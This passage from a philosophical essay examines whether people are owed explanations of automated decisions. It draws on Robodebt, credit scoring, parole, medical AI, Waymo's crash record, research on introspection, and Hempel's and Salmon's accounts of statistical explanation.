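Vredenburgh also has to show that people can correct mistakes when they know only the general rule. Her example is Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to try to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the program averaged her yearly income over all the fortnights.

A casual worker might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claim benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which she had no income. If, for simplicity, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, someone who earns A$1,000 is entitled to only A$200. The program would calculate that the government had overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and she would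 receive a demand for A$5,200, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

Anyone who can do long division can follow this rule, so Robodebt was far easier to explain than a deep network, but it was still unjustified. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a Royal Commission published its final report in July 2023. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), a summary by an Australian government agency, lists the findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. In the preface to the Commission's report, which Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted, the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

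When the Commission's findings came out, Mortgage Business reported that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected less than half of that. The New Daily (2023) put the amount wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, and The Independent reported that the government later agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

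Vredenburgh is right that the explanation helped some people. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, recipients could challenge a debt without learning anything more about how it arose. But the explanation did not stop the scheme. APO's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says heavy public criticism had begun by 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Community Legal Centres Australia adds that many tribunal decisions had rejected the method while the scheme was still running. Vredenburgh warns that an explanation is little use without a right of appeal. Here people had both, and some won their appeals, but the government kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

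### Legal reasons in place of technical ones

If officials had needed to write to the casual worker and name the legal provision that allowed them to treat her as earning A$1,000 in a fortnight when she had no work, they would have struggled to find one, though they could easily have described the calculation. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski defends a standard of this kind for credit scoring. He argues that a refused applicant needs a legal justification, which technical explanations seldom provide.

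Górski points out that the technical methods mainly serve developers, who use them to find bugs and improve their models. An applicant needs knowledge that she can act on. If the bank tells her that her age contributed 40% to the refusal, she still does not know whether the bank is allowed to consider her age or how she could respond. Figures for the model as a whole can mislead her, because income might carry half the weight across all applications even though her credit history decided her case. Górski also cites research in which lawyers were shown legal texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced a program. The lawyers were used to facts and arguments, and did not know what to make of the highlights.

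Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion from how she defends it, and Górski applies this distinction to decisions about people. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired or what went through her mind during the hearing. Polish judges often rely on expert witnesses, but a judge cannot just write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys scores from a credit agency should likewise have to give its own reasons.

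He therefore asks for more about the individual case than Vredenburgh does. Her rule-based explanation could be the same for every refused applicant, while his justification has to address Ana's own facts and contract. He says less about planning ahead. He also presents his standard as the best reading of existing European law, whereas Vredenburgh argues for a moral right.

His standard has the same weakness as Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor, which is that the justification may have little to do with how the decision was made. The comparison with judges is limited, because a judge who cannot find a good argument for her first impression can change the verdict, but the bank's staff start writing after the network has produced its score. Górski would keep technical explanations and have staff translate them into terms the applicant can use. Somebody, perhaps an auditor, would also have to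 check that the justification matches what the model did.

### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar thinks that most Australians, who never received a Robodebt notice, are also owed an explanation, because the government was acting on their behalf. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Computers can concentrate this power in fewer hands. In the past, no single person could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to change how the program measures fairness.

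Lazar asks what someone uses power for, how they use it and who they are. A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Even if a wise and kind dictator did only good things, people would still have reason to overthrow him because he is a dictator. Lazar therefore rejects the idea that justifying the result of a decision is enough, since the right people may not have made it in the right way.

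Lazar's central requirement is publicity. When people use power to govern and the stakes are high, any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether they are using it legitimately and with proper authority. To show why, he imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables at random. A computer picks them in secret and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The computer did pick her, but neither of you can establish it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

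For a computer system, publicity means disclosing which rules it applies and whether anyone changed them to suit the software. The public also has to know what data the system uses, whether a tiny change in that data would reverse the result, and whether the system treats similar people alike, which investigators can test by changing a characteristic that should not matter, such as race. Each decision should also be traceable to somebody with the authority to make it. Large online platforms, for example, tend to remove too much material for possible copyright infringement because this keeps their own costs and legal risks low, and in Lazar's view they are rewriting copyright law without permission.

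Lazar calls his argument complementary to Vredenburgh's, but she thinks explanations are owed to the individual who has to live with a decision, while he thinks they are owed primarily to the political community. For him it is therefore usually enough that an institution can explain its system as a whole and could explain particular decisions on request. This approach suits Robodebt, where the rule itself was at fault and successful individual challenges did not change it. It helps Ana less if her bank's system is defensible and the bank made a mistake only in her case.

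Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, builds on Lazar and partly fills this gap. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri recommends published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered. However, Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. A reassuring but inaccurate letter could strengthen that belief but would not provide what Lazar asks for.

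### The duty to consider someone properly

Vredenburgh and Lazar both consider what people can learn about a decision, whereas Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, look at how the decision-maker treats someone while deciding. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties.

Some of these duties concern evidence. The topics in *What we owe to decision-subjects* include accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. Other duties are practical, such as those concerning the rule a decision-maker uses to get from the evidence to a decision. Suppose a parole board refuses a prisoner on his score alone, without opening his file. It has ignored available evidence about him. If it later sends him a clear explanation of how it calculated the score,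 he will learn that nobody read his file, but the board will still have failed to consider him.

This view differs most clearly from Vredenburgh's in the case of people who would never use an explanation. The board's reasons do little to help a prisoner advocate for himself if he doesn't want to appeal or plan for another hearing, but he can still complain that the board did not consider him properly.

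On this account, opacity matters partly because a board that doesn't know what a score is based on may be unable to tell whether it relied on something inadmissible. But transparent systems can breach the same duties. The points system, for example, does not count the apprenticeship that a prisoner has just finished. A learned model with hundreds of inputs might use more of the relevant evidence than either the points system or a tired judge. Grant and colleagues therefore treat such violations as a weighty consideration against opaque systems, but one that other considerations could outweigh.

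### Keeping the decision with a person

If explanations of deep networks are unreliable, Vredenburgh's position seems to rule these networks out for many serious decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, tries to avoid this result. He agrees that people need reasons to challenge decisions and stay in control of their lives. But he argues that someone must be able to explain the decision itself, and a person who makes it on independent grounds can do so even if an opaque program helped.

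One of his examples is a program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors make the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the program.

Another example is a health insurer whose program automatically pays claims that score high enough. All other claims go to an employee, who assesses them without help from the program and approves many of them. Every rejection therefore comes from a person who can defend it, and nobody needs to contest an approval. Ana's bank could likewise lend automatically to applicants with low predicted risk and give everyone else's file, without the score, to a loan officer. However, the officer might guess why she had been given the file, and she might judge default risk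 less well than the network.

Buijsman warns against the more common arrangement, in which a program proposes a decision and a person checks it. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the program, they usually kept their own answer. People can also trust a program too much. Dell'Acqua found that professional recruiters made less effort with a program that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and did worse as a result.

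These results are a reason not to judge a program by its accuracy alone, but they are weaker evidence for explanations. Buijsman reports that the usual technical explanations do little or nothing to improve how people use a program's advice, although a few designed for a particular task have helped. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it, though the procedural reasons would remain.

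He is stricter than Vredenburgh about individual decisions. He argues that information about a system's purpose, data and performance lets people object to the system, but that someone who wants to challenge a decision to refuse her needs the reasoning behind that decision. He is more permissive about software, since he allows an opaque program even when the stakes are high, provided that its output does not closely match the final decision.

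### What reasons may cost in accuracy

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge the foundation of Vredenburgh's argument. They say that an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it) to serve self-advocacy. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy wherever decision-makers have to discover their criteria instead of setting them in advance. Human decisions involve this trade-off, and AI systems involve a similar one. If a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions worse, the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself justify that duty.

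Casting a play is a decision of this kind. A director may learn what a part needs only by watching forty actors try it. If she had to choose for reasons an outsider could verify, she would probably choose by diplomas and years of experience, and the play would be worse. Similarly, a neural network may learn a useful combination of fifty facts that has no name.

Defenders can reply that the objection does not apply to many of the most serious decisions. Parliament sets the criteria for a benefit, so officials do not have to discover them, and a decision is accurate if it applies them correctly. Cordasco and Véliz themselves accept that people are sometimes owed a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust, which would cover the victims of Robodebt. Vredenburgh already accepts more abstract explanations for benefits such as jobs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about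 choices such as hiring, and about which principle supports the duty to explain other decisions.

The size of the trade-off is also uncertain. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear inverse relation between a model's explainability and its accuracy. This helps defenders but does not refute the objection. One of the studies covered fraud detection, where people can say in advance what they are looking for, and the objection concerns cases where they cannot.

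Even a real loss of accuracy may be acceptable, because Vredenburgh requires only that the loss be tolerable. Explanations can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose an opaque system makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and a simpler one makes 12. If people can use the simpler system's reasons to get 4 of those 12 corrected, 8 mistakes remain. If successful appeals are rare, the opaque system still makes fewer mistakes. Which outcome is more likely depends on how well people can use the reasons they receive.

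Finally, defenders can ask how anyone knows the unexplained decisions are more accurate. Lazar points out that when a judge detains a defendant because of a prediction, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. He is readier to accept an unexplained medical treatment, because trials can show that it works and doctors generally want what their patients want. The employers who rejected Kyle Behm could offer a similar defence only if they had evidence that people who score "red" do worse at the job.

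## The view that tested results are enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used such cases to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. If trials show that an unexplained drug helps patients, doctors are right to use it, and London thinks the same is true of an unexplained program that diagnoses disease. Other philosophers have since extended this argument to loans, welfare and the courts.

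### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London starts from an example in Aristotle. A healer who knows from experience that eating chicken keeps people healthy will do patients more good than someone who has only studied theory, even if the healer doesn't know why chicken is healthy. The theorist may know that lean meat is healthy without knowing that chicken is lean.

Engineers who design a bridge can explain each choice because they know what makes bridges stand or fall. Medical knowledge is much patchier. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach patients, and half of those that get to the last stage of trials fail there, although each had a theory behind it. Acting on theories has also harmed people. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that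 it did not. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people screened for cancer have it. An opaque program finds 92 of them and a readable one finds 85. A hospital that insists on the readable program leaves seven more people undiagnosed, and it needs to explain what patients get in return.

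The usual counterexample is a study of pneumonia in which a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct, but only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it. London concludes instead that hospitals should use the network only to predict who will die under the usual care, since that is what it could learn from its data. He would approve programs as regulators approve drugs, for particular uses, after trials against existing practice and with regular checks afterwards.

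Such trials would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but reading the model exposed it before any patient was at risk. London's argument is also limited to fields where causes are poorly understood, so it does not support a scheme like Robodebt, where nobody needed a trial to find out whether income averaging was correct.

### Explanations that may be unobtainable

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives a more general reason for turning to results. She accepts that people have good reasons to want explanations, such as checking that a decision was fair, working out how to get a better one next time, or judging whether a system harms society as a whole. But she doubts that anyone can supply explanations that serve these purposes.

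Such an explanation has to identify a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. Often it must also include the reason that factor counted. In Taylor's example, a lender refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. Loan history might count because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or only because people with long histories tend to be well off, which would be less fair. The applicant cannot tell which from the lender's answer.

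Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to such explanations. In a complicated system, nobody may be able to reliably identify which factors made the difference, and it does not help applicants if only an ideal observer could. A program also has no motives, so it makes no sense to ask for its reasons. The right would also require banks, hospitals and police forces to disclose far more than anyone has ever demanded of human bank managers or actuaries. Taylor does not think these obstacles rule out the right, but thinks the case for it would have to be very strong.

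The obstacle about motives is less serious than it looks, because the lender's staff decided to use loan history and can be asked why. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret. But a law could end the secrecy, and she agrees that it would then be reasonable to ask for the reasons. The difficulty returns with a deep network, because the staff may have fed in 50 facts simply because they improved the predictions, and would then have no further reason to give.

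Taylor therefore proposes that we judge automated systems by what they do. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face instead of what men feel about them.

She admits that it is unclear how well results can serve each purpose people have for wanting explanations. Fairness seems the easiest, since a regulator can compare refusal rates for different groups without examining how the model works. Personal planning is harder, because Ana could study her bank's default figures and still not know whether to pay off a debt or wait until she has been in her job longer.

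### Karlan and Kugelberg on three versions of the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three versions of the right and conclude that each is either superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at securing what people need.

One version is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, and each complaint could apply to it. A woman who can show from her payslips that the welfare office has her income wrong would not need an explanation. If a deep network made the decision, a faithful explanation might be impossible. And if an official misread a form, a quick second decision by someone else would help her more than an explanation of the first.

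Another version rests on public reason, the idea that a state may use its power over citizens only on grounds that all of them could reasonably accept. John Rawls is its best-known defender. On this view, citizens could demand such grounds whenever the state uses an algorithm on them, but the grounds may concern the policy of using it rather than how it works. A tax office that uses an opaque program to choose firms for audit could defend it by showing that it finds more fraud and audits fewer honest firms than inspectors did.

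The remaining version is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system, which is close to what Vredenburgh and Lazar want. The case for rejecting it seems to me the least convincing of the three. A critic could say that inspectors who test the system on thousands of cases would protect people better than a public description that few will read. But the inspectors could not choose their tests without knowing what the system is for, what data it uses and which rules it should follow. They would need much of the explanation themselves, and publishing it would take little extra work.

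Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that defenders of the right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar parts of public policy. A central bank may set interest rates with the help of models that hardly any borrowers could understand. The rates can cause a family to lose its home, but few people think each borrower has a right to an explanation of the model.

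They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to discover that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Their frequency is hard to know, because a mistake that only an explanation would reveal goes uncounted when nobody gives one. Kyle Behm's father could file a complaint only because a friend happened to tell Kyle about his "red" score.

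### Trusting a system nobody can explain

Even if people have no right to an explanation, they may have a right to a justification. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), an essay in Oxford's research archive, proposes such a right. It holds that people can trust an unexplained system if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

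Babic and colleagues first try to show that trust and understanding are separate. Scientists do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of the trials and because they believe the regulator cares about their safety. Understanding can also reduce trust. Suppose a simple program ranks patients fairly for donor organs, except that it lowers by a tenth the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who fully understood this program would trust it less.

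The sports car example may undermine the view that tested results are enough. If only a handful of patients in a thousand drive a sports car, a reduction of a tenth would probably never show up in the figures, and people would discover the flaw by reading the program.

The main example Babic and colleagues give is a queue for kidneys. It contains 50 Black patients in their twenties who are otherwise healthy and 50 white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. A program puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57 and asks why. Babic and colleagues think he needs moral reasons rather than a technical account of the program's output. Such reasons include how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how many years of good health it would bring, and whether race played any part. They find it hard to see how anyone could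 justify Tom's place by these standards. One could try to defend it if a fair lottery had set the positions, but they doubt that a lottery is an acceptable way to hand out scarce organs in ordinary times.

They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the results or both. In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may stand if the white patients are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses the disease more often in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the hospital has to find out what caused them before it can justify them. It might do so by examining the refused patients rather than the program, but it would still be looking for an explanation.

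Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court. An appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not normally ask what really motivated her. They mention a bribe as an exception. This exception shows that sound stated reasons are enough only while people can assume that nothing improper lies behind them. When a machine makes the decision, somebody has to check that assumption, as with Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor.

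On the Oxford view, not every decision needs a justification. A firm that trades shares by computer thousands of times a day owes nobody an account of each trade. A patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to a justification. In cases between these two, people could apply for one, much as they apply for leave to appeal. People should write the justifications, because facts alone cannot settle which moral principle to follow. The Oxford view is therefore more demanding than London's, requiring both a tested system and a person who can defend what it does.

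### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are the clearest example outside medicine of results that anyone can count. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

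Waymo takes the average rate at which human drivers crash in the areas where its cars drive, works out how many crashes they would have had over the same distance, and compares that number with its own. It includes every crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%, which implies that they had about 185 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,025. They had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

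These figures cover only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out, so they don't measure how the cars would perform on an icy mountain pass. The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and a careful driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are also too rare for a confident comparison. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to kill only about three people over the whole distance.

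An average can also hide a bad result in one place. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million of the driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But in Austin, the cars crashed more often than people did.

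Even so, this is strong evidence, and none of it depends on knowing why a car braked or swerved. Pedestrians also seem to benefit, which matters because a car could reduce injuries overall by protecting its passengers at the expense of people on foot. Quartz reports that crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 93% in an earlier analysis of 220 million miles.

The method works because a crash is visible whoever is driving, almost everyone agrees that it is bad, and there are plenty of human drivers for comparison. Few decisions about loans or parole meet the first two conditions. Most driving also involves no moral dilemma, so the record is better evidence of the cars' skill than of their ethics. (Who should compensate the people hurt in the remaining crashes is a separate question of liability.)

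### The double-standard argument

Defenders of tested results can also ask whether people explain their decisions any better than machines do. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. They criticize, among others, a British parliamentary committee, which wrote in 2018 that it was unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

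A judge who passes sentence gives the same kind of reasons that people give for everyday choices, such as staying at home on Saturday because they overspent last week and are saving for a house. She may list the factors she weighed, but how she arrived at the weights remains hidden, perhaps even from her. Appeals only partly help, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was truthful.

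Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to explanation. They want machine decisions to be explained the way people explain theirs, for example by listing the factors that counted most or describing what would have changed the result. A car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They think the amount of explanation we demand should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

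In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) also recommend a similar standard for people and machines, at least for now. They point out that society does not demand explanations for everything, because explanations take time. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors do not, since they make fewer mistakes and could spend the time seeing patients. Society typically demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, finding a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one.

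### How well people know their own reasons

The double-standard argument depends on the claim that people often misreport why they did something. The classic evidence comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

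The shoppers as a group were clearly wrong about what influenced them. But some of them would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, and we cannot tell from the study which ones. The task was also odd, because there was no good reason to prefer any pair over the others.

Experiments on "choice blindness" test how individuals explain their own choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps, including those they reported noticing only afterwards. Some justified their choice by a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had, and which therefore could not have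 been the reason for their original choice.

People can be mistaken even about their moral views, which one might expect them to know better than their taste in faces. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague gave 160 people a survey on moral questions and secretly reversed two of each person's answers before discussing the answers with them. 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

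The most famous study of real decisions is less reliable. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day, but the share fell almost to zero before the meal break and then returned to about 65%. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges send people back to prison without knowing why. Babic and colleagues cite the study for the more cautious point that a judge's written opinion may not reveal what caused her decision.

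Critics soon pointed out that the order of the cases was not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would end each session with refusals. Fatigue may still have some effect, but it is probably much smaller than the raw drop.

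This dispute is awkward for both sides. Counting the judges' results revealed the pattern, which nobody could have found by reading their reasons. But the count did not show what the pattern meant, and researchers had to learn how the boards scheduled their cases to find out.

The experiments make it hard to maintain that the reasons people give always explain their decisions faithfully while a machine's never do, but they do not show that people are usually wrong about themselves. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because a form is missing probably knows why she refused. People may also overestimate how well they understand one another. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that this is why people worry more about algorithms than about judges, recruiters and doctors, who do not have to explain every decision either.

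*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* offers a good reply to the double-standard argument while accepting all this evidence. Hill grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that hidden processes are more dangerous in machines. Human minds evolved slowly and are much alike, so we know roughly what mistakes and prejudices to expect. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different purposes, so a hidden process could discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

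Hill's reply is strongest for new systems. It is somewhat weaker for a program that has been used unchanged for years and has passed tests on many groups, because we then know a good deal about its mistakes as well.

### What a record of results leaves out

Like the parole records, a bank's records contain no outcomes for the people it refused, so nobody will know whether Ana would have repaid. The bank's results could look excellent even if its model badly overestimated the risk of everyone above the cut-off.

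Defenders of tested results can reply that the bank should run an experiment by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whose predicted risk, like Ana's, is 31%. By the figures used earlier, a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses three. If the model is right, 31 applicants will default and the bank will lose 24 units. If only 18 default, the bank will earn 28 units and discover that it has been turning away good customers. This is a good answer for loans but much harder to accept for parole, since few people would agree to release prisoners at random to see what they do. Researchers can compare strict and lenient judges who happen to get similar cases, but they learn little this way about the prisoners whom even the lenient judges keep in.

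Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It did well by the measure its makers had chosen, accurately predicting how much each patient would cost. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program gave Black patients lower scores and they missed out on care. People who think tested results are enough can fairly point out that the researchers found the problem by comparing scores with patients' actual health, which is itself a test of results. The researchers also had to know that the program predicted costs, however, and to argue that need mattered more.

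London and the Oxford philosophers do not deny that choosing the measure is a moral decision that people have to make and defend. An explicit measure has the advantage that others can see and criticise it, whereas a judge may never say what she is aiming at.

Another objection is that people can be questioned. If a prisoner asks a parole judge why she ignored his apprenticeship, she may realise she overlooked it and change her mind. Her reasons can also bind her in later cases. If she writes that a job offer counts in a prisoner's favour, the next prisoner with a job offer can hold her to it. The experiments on stockings and faces did not test this ability, because they examined whether people report past causes correctly, not whether they can respond to a new argument. The survey on moral questions is more troubling, since it suggests that people sometimes defend whatever position they believe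 to be theirs. But a judge with a file to consult and a lawyer to contradict her is in a better position to correct herself than someone filling in a questionnaire.

A bank could provide something similar for an opaque model by letting an employee hear objections and overrule the score. People could then question the employee, and the model's record cannot take her place. The bank could test whether she would improve on the model's decisions. *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article, ends by asking whether people might instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

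Finally, a method's average accuracy is not an adequate answer to someone it wrongly refused. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 good applicants and a new model wrongly refuses only eight. Before anyone applies, every good applicant who knows nothing more about her own chances has reason to prefer the model. Afterwards, eight people have been refused a loan they should have had, and the loan officers might have approved some of them. The bank can tell them that it used the more accurate method. This justifies the choice of method, and it would be unreasonable to demand one that makes no mistakes. But the bank would say the same to the people it refused correctly, so its answer includes nothing specific to any of the eight.

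## Can statistics about many people give reasons about one?

A bank that defends refusing a loan by pointing to the accuracy of its method is citing figures about its past borrowers. Pereira's complaint about "statistical drawers" is that a program trained on such figures can give no better defence. He objects to statistical explanation, which accounts for a single case by how often an outcome occurs among similar cases. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether this explains anything, and courts have long had to decide whether such figures are enough to hold someone liable.

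Ana has not defaulted, so there is no default to explain yet. But the philosopher Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the debate, held that a good explanation shows that the event "was to be expected". If he was right, anything that would explain Ana's default after it happened is also a reason to expect it now.

### Penicillin and vitamin C

Hempel's example is a man called John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones was almost certain to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls this kind of explanation the inductive-statistical model. Under this model, the argument explains Jones's recovery because it makes it highly probable. If fewer than half of treated patients recovered quickly, the penicillin could not explain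 his recovery.

The rate must also come from the right group. Suppose Jones's doctors know that his strain of the bacteria resists penicillin. Few people with that strain recover quickly, so the doctors cannot cite the rate for all patients. Hempel therefore added a requirement of maximal specificity: if what we know places someone in a narrower group with a different rate, we must use that group's rate. Hempel (1968) later revised the wording in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* in response to objections. The requirement depends on what people know at the time, so a new laboratory test can make an acceptable explanation unacceptable.

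Ana's score of 31% meets this standard poorly. If another bank lent to her and she defaulted, the score could not explain the default, because 69% of borrowers with that score repay. If anything, the score is a reason to expect her to repay. The first bank may still have good financial reasons to refuse her, but these are not reasons to expect her to default.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that high probability is the wrong requirement. Suppose John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week when people take vitamin C, so the argument has the same form as the one about penicillin. But colds clear up in a week anyway, and the vitamin made no difference.

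Salmon concluded that an explanation should cite whatever changes the probability. Within a group A, a factor C matters to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

In this statistical-relevance model, an explanation has three parts. The first is the rate of the outcome in the whole group. The second is a division of that group into smaller groups that Salmon calls homogeneous, meaning that dividing them further would not change the rates. The third is which of these smaller groups the individual belongs to.

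This suits Ana's case better. The bank can tell her that 20% of its borrowers default and that 31% of those with her income and address do. It does not matter that 31% is low. But the same facts would explain her default if she defaulted and her repayment if she repaid, an odd consequence of the model that Salmon accepted. Such statistics may be all anyone can give for a radioactive atom, because no further fact in physics distinguishes the atoms that decay from the rest, but there is nearly always more to find out about a borrower.

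### Why Salmon turned to causes

A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but it does not explain the storm. In 1971, Salmon thought that statistics alone could account for this. Once you know that the air pressure has dropped over the whole region, the reading on your barometer no longer changes the probability of a storm. Salmon said that the regional pressure "screens off" the barometer, which is why he left the barometer out of the explanation.

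This works for the barometer, but statistics cannot always separate causes from symptoms. Suppose a lender finds that people who miss phone bills default more often, but that missed bills no longer predict default once it knows whether someone has lost her job. Losing a job may cause both the missed bills and the default. Or the phone company may cut off a casual worker for missing her bills, so that her employer cannot reach her to offer shifts, and she loses the job and then defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common cause and a chain of causes can produce the same pattern of statistical relevance. The difference matters to the borrower because paying the phone bill would protect her only in the second case.

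By 1984 Salmon had given up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms. His later account explains an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where they affected one another, such as the paths of two billiard balls and their collision. On this account, the explanation of a default might be that a shop closed, the borrower's wages stopped and their savings ran out in March.

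A table of default rates does not explain why a particular person defaults, and neither do the weights of a network trained on the same records. The bank can make predictions without such an explanation, just as a sailor can rely on a barometer without a theory of storms. But it needs one to tell Ana what would make her less likely to default. Pereira is therefore right that a score, whether from a deep network or a table, does not explain what a person will do.

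### Four default rates for Ana

So far, the bank has compared Ana with borrowers who share her income and address. Suppose its records also allow other comparisons.

| Past borrowers who share Ana's | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | Decision with a 25% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1,000 | 260 | 26% | refuse |
| address | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | lend |
| income and address | 200 | 62 | 31% | refuse |
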